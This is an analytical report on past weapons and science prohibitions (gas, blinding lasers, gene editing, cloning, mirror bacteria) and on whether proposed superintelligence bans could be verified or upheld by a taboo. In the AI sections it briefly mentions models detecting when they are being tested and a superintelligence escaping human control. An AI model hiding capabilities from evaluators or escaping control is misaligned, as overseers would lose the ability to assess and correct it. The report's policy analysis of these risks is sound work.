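Each measure has its own problems. Islamic State might have used mustard gas whatever Syria did. The five states that left the landmine treaty may have been responding to the same threat rather than imitating one another. States that break a prohibition are often penalised for something else. The UN imposed heavy sanctions on Iraq in 1990 for invading Kuwait, and most sanctions on Russia are for invading Ukraine. The fairest comparison is between the penalty for using gas and the penalty for killing as many people with conventional weapons. Price points out that more than 100,000 deaths in Syria had not moved the United States and others to act as the Ghouta gas attack did. By that comparison, the norm against chemical weapons was strong in 2013, although it had done little for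 Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s.

A prohibition can survive an unpunished breach, though not every breach strengthens it. Impunity helped Iraq continue its chemical attacks, but the wider ban survived and gained inspectors. Over the next few years, the best evidence that the gas ban is decaying would be other armies adopting the tear gas tactics that Ukraine describes, or a confirmed chloropicrin attack that has no consequences for the attacker. For the landmine ban, it would be withdrawals by countries that face no threat comparable to Russia.

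## Bans agreed before a technology is in use

People condemned gas and nuclear weapons after seeing their effects. Governments have sometimes tried to act earlier. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas shells before any army had used them in war, but it failed within sixteen years. A ban on blinding lasers has lasted much longer. Scientists have also tried to hold back research in their own fields, including some that colleagues and companies want to do.

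### Lasers that blind

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who worked for a ban. The ICRC had no soldiers blinded by lasers to show, so its 1994 brochure drew on the stigma of gas, with a picture of men blinded by it in the First World War and a title that linked the gas of 1918 to the lasers of the 1990s.

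Blinding laser weapons were nearly ready by 1995. Norinco, a Chinese company, showed a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair and advertised that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet, and it wanted about 2,500. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield lasers without fully fielding one.

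On 31 August 1995 the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle laser. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, announced a ban on using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch and members of Congress had pressed for a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected the wording was meant to protect the rifle laser, which the army described as a weapon against optical equipment. But on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing a treaty, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the programme.

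The delegates adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons eight days later. It forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of the weapons' combat functions. Like the Geneva Protocol, it lets states make and keep the weapons it covers. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that a production ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Delegates also ran out of time for an Austrian proposal that parties consult one another about problems in applying the rules.

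The ban is narrow because armies routinely use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. It exempts blindness that such lasers cause incidentally. Michael Matheson, a former head of the American delegation, told a 2022 webinar held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that the narrow scope had helped persuade reluctant states.

The Protocol also left some gaps. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses, so whether it covers a soldier looking through binoculars is open to dispute, even though binoculars make the injury worse. Lasers that temporarily dazzle people remain legal, as RSIS (2018), a Singapore research school, points out. Doswald-Beck warns that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

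The Protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reports that by 2015 no party had violated it and no state had used a blinding laser in armed conflict. This record is impressive, but outsiders have had to piece it together from scattered reports. A Chinese military publication described new "blinding laser weapons", and an American official told the Washington Free Beacon that they appeared to violate the Protocol. Stars and Stripes' *U.S. says Apache copters were targeted by laser weapons near Korean DMZ* describes laser alarms going off in two American helicopters near North Korea. Neither pilot was hurt, and an ordinary rangefinder could have set off the alarms.

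Nobody has the job of settling such questions. At the UNODA webinar, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that governments had avoided discussing how the Protocol was working because they feared reopening the negotiations.

### How much the laser ban cost

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, thinks the laser ban worked largely because states gave up little. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. These include that the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, that armies have not yet adopted it, that the ban is narrow and that others can identify violations. The laser ban had many of these features. Armies understood what blinding lasers would do and could often get the same result by dazzling the enemy. They could also still use lasers to kill, and Crootof calls this distinction between blinding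 and killing "morally bizarre".

Crootof was answering Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which treats the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, but argues that a more revolutionary weapon needs a ban even more urgently. That argument is a good reason to want a ban, but it gives little reason to expect states to agree to one. Events so far support Crootof's view. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a review conference of the same weapons convention failed to open negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

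Human Rights Watch's 1995 research supports her on the lasers. Drawing on people who had worked on the American programmes, it concluded that the weapons would add little in a major war, where other precise weapons were available, and that their weight, cost and unreliability counted against them in smaller conflicts. Experts at an ICRC meeting in 1991 also expected rich countries to lose their lead within 20 or 30 years, after which their own soldiers would be targets. A wealthy army could therefore have good reason to prefer that nobody have the weapon.

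However, low military value is only part of the explanation. The US Army wanted its rifle laser, had a contract for it and had a legal opinion that it was lawful. Early in 1995, before any treaty existed, American marines took another laser to Somalia, and senior officials reportedly stopped its experimental use at the last moment for "humane reasons" (Human Rights Watch 1995). Disgust at blinding people seems to have influenced officials who were choosing between modest benefits and bad publicity. It is much less clear that disgust would have stopped them from using a laser that won battles.

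### Gene-edited babies

Biologists have a tradition of policing themselves. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists observed it. It lasted only months, and they expected to resume the experiments. They lifted it in February 1975 after a meeting at Asilomar in California produced safety guidelines.

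Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a technique for altering DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier in the 2010s. In March 2015 eighteen authors, including two of the Asilomar organisers, wrote in *Science* to "strongly discourage" anyone from trying to make a baby this way. An international summit that December called it irresponsible to proceed until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" in its favour. Reports from the US National Academies in 2017 and Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 2018 also insisted on public debate first.

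Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor and one of the eighteen authors, wrote in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* that scientists had found it easy to swear off heritable editing while it was impossible, and that doing so had made other gene therapy more acceptable. He also expected little demand for heritable editing, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can create several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. Very few couples, such as two people who both have cystic fibrosis, need editing to have a healthy child of their own.

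He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead in secret. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents he had filed in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and he then announced in online videos that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later.

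At least seven American academics knew or had hints of what He Jiankui was planning, according to *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019). All said they had advised him against it, and a few had known of the pregnancies for months, but none told anyone in authority. One of them, Matthew Porteus of Stanford, said he had thought about reporting it but did not know whom to tell. Scientists may also keep quiet because they rely on confidentiality to discuss unpublished work, and because an informer may lose friends or face a lawsuit. David Baltimore, who chaired the committee that organised the 2018 summit, called the affair a "failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

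He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Greely had also wanted scientists to shun him, so that no ambitious researcher would see such an experiment as a route to fame. There was a precedent in Martin Cline, who lost positions and grants after carrying out unapproved gene therapy in 1980 and never recovered his career. Scientists did not shun He completely, since he returned to research after his release in 2022.

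In the seven years after the announcement, nobody else publicly confirmed the birth of a gene-edited child. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, but his country's health ministry called it premature. Laws now provide much of the restraint that professional disapproval provided before. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo, and since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications for clinical trials involving edited embryos.

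By late 2025 companies were nevertheless working openly on embryo editing. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had announced research meant to make it safe, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. That May, three cell and gene therapy organisations had called for a ten-year moratorium.

The companies can claim to be acting within the scientific consensus, because that consensus was always conditional. Even at the 2018 summit, days after He's announcement, the organisers condemned his work but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Greely complained that they had dropped the demand for public agreement. Unlike a taboo, this prohibition comes with conditions for lifting it, and some of its strongest supporters are trying to meet them.

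### Human cloning

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many governments banned human reproductive cloning, which means making a baby with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person. The United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty, but its members could not agree whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well, and in 2005 it adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The negotiators of the laser ban had avoided a similar dispute by keeping their ban narrow.

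There is still no proven case of a cloned baby. Stigma did not stop everyone from trying, or at least from claiming to have tried. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced a cloned girl but never produced evidence. A few fertility doctors also promised clones. If stigma had been the only obstacle, one of these people would probably have succeeded.

Biology was a serious obstacle to human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Human cells were harder to clone, and the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk, who claimed to have cloned human embryos, turned out in 2005 to have faked his results. Scientists did not obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013. In 2018 a Chinese team reported two healthy cloned monkeys after transferring 79 embryos, made with cells from a fetus, to 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from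 adult monkeys, which is closer to copying a living person, the two monkeys that were born soon died. Attempting this with humans would require dozens of women willing to risk miscarriage or the death of their babies.

Demand for human cloning is probably small too, because most infertile couples have better options. But some people pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead dog, and a few bereaved parents might want to clone a dead child.

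Technical failure and small demand are enough to explain the first twenty years without human clones. Stigma may have contributed to the technical failure, because hardly any respectable scientist or investor has tried to make human cloning work. Price and Tannenwald make a similar argument about armies that never trained to use gas. The argument is plausible in both cases, but we cannot learn from cloning how strong the stigma is until the method becomes reasonably safe.

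### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things nearly always use only one of the two. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, would be built from the opposite forms. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make them in 10 to 30 years.

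In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* ("Mirror biology alert"). Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria both recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants. The group asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them. One member, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project.

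Scientists seem to agree unusually broadly that creating mirror life is a bad idea. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass, who says that nearly everyone agrees. But Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is harder than it sounds. Mirror-image molecules may make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and the tools for producing them are also steps towards a living mirror cell. Scientists who agree that nobody should make such a cell can still disagree about how far research leading towards one should go.

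Restraint on mirror life is still mostly voluntary. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid mirror bacteria as weapons, but it does not stop peaceful research. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are now pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. The November 2026 guide by Kalra and colleagues describes policy discussions as "emerging" and is meant to give officials the basic facts, which suggests that many governments are at an early stage.

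### Which restraint has been tested

The table compares the four technologies.

| Technology | How clear is the line? | What is it worth? | Who must take part? | When would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Fairly clear, with gaps for dazzling and binoculars | Modest; armies have substitutes | A manufacturer and an army | Soon after use, though the cause may be disputed |
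| Heritable genome editing | Clear: a pregnancy from an edited embryo | Little for now; possibly much more if it becomes safe | A small team, a clinic and willing parents | Perhaps never, unless someone talks |
| Reproductive cloning | Clear: a pregnancy from a cloned embryo | Little | A skilled team and many egg donors and surrogates | Perhaps years later; a DNA test could prove it |
| Mirror bacteria | Clear at the end, disputed on the way there | Little beyond what mirror molecules already offer | Several specialised laboratories, for now | Possibly only after an escape |

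A clear line makes agreement easier, but it is weak evidence that restraint will last. All four technologies have at least one fairly clear line, and He Jiankui crossed one that everybody in his field understood.

Involving more people does not reliably expose a secret project. He Jiankui's confidants kept quiet, and the far larger Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for years. The need for many people probably restrains a project more because specialists can refuse to help. Building a mirror cell currently depends on skills that few laboratories have, and some of the people with those skills signed the warning. This protection will weaken as the methods become easier.

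A researcher who breaks the rules for fame has to tell people about it, as He Jiankui did. A clinic with private clients or a government working in secret does not have to tell anyone, so professional restraint is likely to be less effective against them.

Restraint is best tested when the technology is valuable. The laser ban passed a real but fairly easy test, since two countries had weapons almost ready and apparently gave them up. The rule against gene-edited babies failed once and then held, at a time when editing was dangerous and most parents had a better alternative. Cloning has mainly tested what is biologically possible rather than whether scientists would hold back. Mirror bacteria have hardly tested restraint at all, although Adamala gave up work she had wanted to do. A harder test would be a safe edit that protected children from a common disease, or a mirror cell that made valuable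 drugs cheaply, because scientists would have to refuse something that patients and investors badly wanted.

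## Which proposed AI prohibitions could not be inspected

States would find it much harder to forgo superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, than blinding lasers, because some of the world's richest companies want to build it. By late 2026 campaigners and legislators had proposed several bans. Most include some way of checking compliance, but some parts of AI development leave so little for inspectors to see that a ban on them would rest on trust, whatever verification its text required.

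### What the proposals forbid

In October 2025, researchers and public figures published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Like the scientists' rule against gene-edited babies, it set conditions for lifting the ban. It did not say how anyone would check compliance, since it was an appeal rather than a draft law.

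Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both hardware and research. The coalition would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. (DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24.) Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored building. People could still use existing models.

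Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban covers any system that outperforms people in most domains, or that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Until a new federal department had staff and rules, developers would also have to pause their work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. A broader clause, according to Reason's hostile commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can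 automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the new department would monitor frontier AI, and the maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison.

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and that such private members' bills very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government does not support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can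 neutralise or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Developing, deploying or operating it, or automating AI research, would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep registers of their customers. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without the company watching.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, bans nothing. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)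 sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. Those auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the procedures do not limit what it may build.

Both bills ban the use of superintelligence, meaning its deployment or operation. The American clause on certain systems and MIRI's limit on private chip clusters ban possession, and the limits on training and research ban development. The drafters care most about the development bans because they think a ban on use would come too late if a finished superintelligence could escape human control. The plans therefore resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the Geneva Protocol. Breaches of their use bans would also be harder to notice than gas attacks, because a company that runs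 a forbidden model inside its own building creates no victim who would complain.

### What inspectors could count

Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A prohibition on constructing those buildings, such as the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders proposed in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would be the easiest to check, because anyone can see a construction site.

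A limit on training is harder to check. The plan of Scher and colleagues amounts to four steps:

1. Inspectors track new chips. Only a handful of companies, such as TSMC and Samsung, can make the most advanced ones.
2. They find the chips that already exist, using supply records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.
3. Owners move large clusters into buildings that inspectors can visit.
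4. Inspectors establish what the chips there are doing, above all whether they are training a new model or running an old one.

The fourth step is the least developed. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because engineers have not yet built tamper-resistant monitors into them.

The plan allows 16 unmonitored chips because a cluster that small could hardly break the main limit of 10^24 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and half that is a reasonable working speed, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach the limit. But the same legal cluster, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks. Its owner could therefore easily do medium-sized runs without the approval that the plan requires.

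Operations are also easier to check than abilities. Both bills define superintelligence by what a system can do, and even an inspector with full access to a model could miss some of its abilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Counting operations avoids this problem, but the count is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

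### What leaves few traces

Research on better algorithms needs much less hardware than training a leading model. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, which eight H100s could perform in three days. Eight H100s provide more computing power than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

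Developers say that many ideas that work well at small scale fail at large scale, and some of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. Researchers who want to advance the frontier may therefore need larger clusters at some point, which would make the researchers easier to find. This need for larger clusters is the best reason to think that limits on hardware would also slow research, but it is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing power holds research back.

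A finished model is even harder to control. It is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and ControlAI's draft would have courts order the weights and every copy destroyed after a conviction. But no inspector could confirm that the last copy had been destroyed. Syria hid chemical rockets from inspectors for more than a decade, and weights can be stored on a drive small enough to fit in a drawer. A hidden copy is of little use without chips to run it, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

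The private use of AI to speed up AI research may be the hardest activity to see, because from outside it looks like any other use of a data centre. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR could make this estimate because Anthropic gave it internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

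The day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Casar later said that a "skinny bill" limited to RSI might win Republican support. But that bill would leave out most of what inspectors could count under the full bill.

### Why better algorithms widen the gap

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less hardware. A limit of 10^24 operations therefore permits more capable models every year, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

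Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year. Training a model that takes 10^25 operations today, the threshold in the American bill, would occupy 16 H100s for about 40 years. After five years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 15 months. To offset this, the coalition would have to cut the legal cluster size from 16 chips to half a chip. Long before the limit fell that low, inspectors would be looking for single computers in offices and universities.

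The halving rate is only an assumption, but any steady progress would eventually have the same effect. The ban on large training runs, which inspectors can check, therefore depends on a ban on research, which they mostly cannot. This is why MIRI's plan restricts both. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because of stigma, lost investment and fear of prison. If progress slowed in proportion, the five halvings would take at least 50 years, so a research ban could cause a long delay even if some people broke it. The guess is speculative and assumes that research still needs willing people.

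### Looking for hidden research

Scher lists 28 measures that could give governments more confidence in a research ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at companies and laboratories that have declared themselves, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Declared companies are easier to inspect. Inspectors could work there full time, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations, or AI could read the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Outsiders would then need proof that the AI had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Companies could also register research plans in advance, which would mainly prevent accidental violations but would also make it harder to claim that a deliberate violation was an accident.

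One of the cleverer measures would have inspectors review the code for every big training run on monitored chips and look for undisclosed methods. It relies on secret research being worth most when applied on a large scale. A government could still develop new algorithms on a hidden cluster, but it would risk discovery if it used them in the largest data centres. The check fails if the government also has a large hidden data centre.

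Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could add asylum for an informant's family. Such sources have a mixed record, as the Soviet germ programme and the gene-edited babies showed. Spies also have less to look for in AI research than in most weapons programmes, since only the chips and data centres have much of a physical presence.

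The small number of experts currently makes a ban on AI research easier to verify. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and watch for sudden disappearances. But AI is taking over more of the research, and a copied model has no conscience or family and cannot defect. Once models can do the work alone, a secret project will need only computing power. Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest challenge and is uncertain how well governments could verify a research ban.

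National laws do not let states verify each other's compliance. ControlAI's draft formally applies to the British government as well as to companies, but the inspectors would answer to the home secretary. China could not tell whether the inspectors had overlooked a British military laboratory, and Britain would have the same difficulty with a Chinese law. The draft therefore requires the government to seek a treaty that includes its own inspections.

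The ratings in the table assume that states agree to inspections and cooperate with them. Without such an agreement, checking any of the prohibitions would depend on what intelligence services could find. The history of unverified bans applies most directly to the prohibitions that rest on trust. For hidden research and model weights, the closest precedent is the germ weapons ban, not the ban on using gas.

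| Prohibition | Kind of ban | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building large new data centres | Possession | Inspectable | Buildings and power supplies are visible |
| Training runs that need thousands of chips | Development | Inspectable | Few companies make the chips, and large clusters are hard to hide; checking what they do still needs new tools |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings | Possession | Partly inspectable | Inspectors can track new chips, but small clusters of old ones are easy to miss |
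| Offering superintelligence to the public | Use | Partly inspectable | Outsiders would notice the product, but tests may not show everything it can do |
| Automating AI research at declared companies | Use and development | Partly inspectable | Inspectors could read code and logs if the company cooperated |
| Automating AI research on hidden chips | Use and development | Rests on trust | It needs no large staff and produces nothing that outsiders must see |
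| Small experiments on better algorithms | Development | Rests on trust | Fewer than eight H100s are often enough |
| Keeping copies of a banned model's weights | Possession | Rests on trust | Copies are small, and nobody can prove that none remain |

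## Could a taboo restrain the development of superintelligence without inspection?

If inspectors cannot find a hidden research project, something else has to keep people from starting one. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence think moral disgust or fear of dying could do it. Sceptics reply that the potential profit and power are too great for either to work. Some strategists would rather rely on threats to sabotage a rival's project.

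### Starving a field of people and money

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in May 2023 that moral stigma could delay advanced AI for decades. He thinks the field's reputation sustains its supply of talent and money, which many forecasters assume will continue. Mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI or AI-assisted killings could turn the public against the field. Skilled researchers would then move to other well-paid software work. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, as would suppliers, banks and landlords who feared being stigmatized themselves. Miller expects AI researchers to give in quickly because they are used to being admired and have little experience of being hated.

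On this argument, a taboo would also partly make up for the lack of inspectors, because people who regarded the work as evil would watch for it among their colleagues and relatives and report it.

Some AI researchers have begun to voice alarm about their own field. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned and issued a public warning, according to an article that month on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at full speed.

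A warning can create a stigma whatever the motive behind it, as the chemical manufacturers' horror stories about gas did in the 1920s. The same could be true of AI companies' warnings, which some people suspect are a sales pitch. The science writer Fang Shimin (2026) quotes the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who compared such warnings to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming.

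Miller's argument is weakest where customers or governments want what the stigmatised people make. Pornography is a large industry despite widespread disapproval, and cybercrime flourishes in countries whose governments tolerate it. Stigma also drives out the most scrupulous people first, so those who remain may be the least careful. A government can shelter its scientists from public opinion, as the Soviet Union did with its germ weapons programme. The harms most likely to enrage the public, such as lost jobs and fake pornography, come from ordinary AI, so a backlash could damage many harmless products and miss a small secret project.

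### Fear of dying

Another argument for restraint does not need anybody to feel shame. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its makers. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, concludes that a government which understood this would have no reason to cheat. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues similarly that no country has an interest in anybody building it, itself included. (Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, the group behind the British bill.)

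This argument would be right if leaders were certain of the danger. The website concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it believed it had a 95 per cent chance of gaining great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A small calculation shows how much that decision depends on the odds and on what a government believes about its rivals.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, the status quo at 0 and human extinction at −10. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. Building one then has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, so the government builds only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

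Now suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a rival will build one if it doesn't, and it values losing the race at −1. Staying out is no longer safe. It is worth half of −10*p* − (1 − *p*), and building is the better choice whenever *p* is below about 23 per cent. A government that was sure its rival would go ahead would build at any risk short of certain death. (The example assumes that whoever builds first stops the other, and that the risk is the same for both.)

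Fear of extinction can therefore replace inspection only if leaders are close to certain of the danger. If they are less sure, they also need to know that their rivals are holding back, which inspectors would tell them. The book's website itself calls for monitoring, strict enforcement and, as a last resort, military force.

The site's nuclear example doesn't help its case, because a ban on superintelligence would have to stop states from building it. The site points out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die.

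### Profit, prestige and a blurred line

Dasdan (2025) uses game theory to make the sceptical case in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, arguing that each developer does better by continuing whether or not its competitors pause, although all would be better off if everyone paused. Dasdan also compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight points and finds AI the hardest to restrain on every one. For instance, military and civilian AI are the same technology, and leading in AI brings prestige, unlike leading in poison gas, which brought disgrace.

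Some of these comparisons oversimplify. Dasdan describes biological weapons plants as observable, but the Soviet Union hid dozens of sites for years. Dasdan also says that AI has no substitute. That is true of AI as a whole, but most of the proposed bans would let people keep today's models, which might be an adequate substitute for more advanced ones for many purposes. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that restraint fails under pressure, since both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. But no norm forbade drones, so their spread shows what happens without a taboo.

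The point about prestige is harder to answer, because no government after 1918 spoke of gas the way governments now speak of AI. Zhou Li observes in a Chinese essay of September 2026 that every major country treats AI as a commanding height to be seized and invests heavily in it.

In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that no test distinguishes a superintelligence from other advanced AI, or research that leads to one from research that does not. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related work, including work on benefits such as self-driving cars that could prevent most road deaths. "No superintelligence" also lacks the clarity that Schelling saw in "no gas", because it doesn't specify what level of intelligence is prohibited.

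### Is the public revolted?

Most Americans are worried about AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64 per cent. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

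People who worry about AI do not necessarily want to forbid it, though. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that more people prefer slowing to stopping.

The clearest evidence comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. When it simply asked whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it, 82 per cent did. When it made them choose between policies, support for a temporary ban on more powerful systems depended heavily on the alternative:

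| Choice offered | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The public's view seems closer to the scientists' rule on gene-edited babies, which forbids the act until it is safe. People who thought building superintelligence was wrong in itself would still want to forbid it after being offered safety standards. Opinion could still change. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence outright, but a popular-sounding bill is more likely to win support when people are asked about it alone than when they must choose between policies.

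It is also unclear what people fear. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Only the second worry clearly supports a ban on superintelligence. A sense of inevitability may weaken the norm further. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, only 5 per cent of Americans wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but most expected somebody to build it anyway. People can also dislike a technology and keep using it. Gallup notes that young American adults have grown more negative about AI while adopting it.

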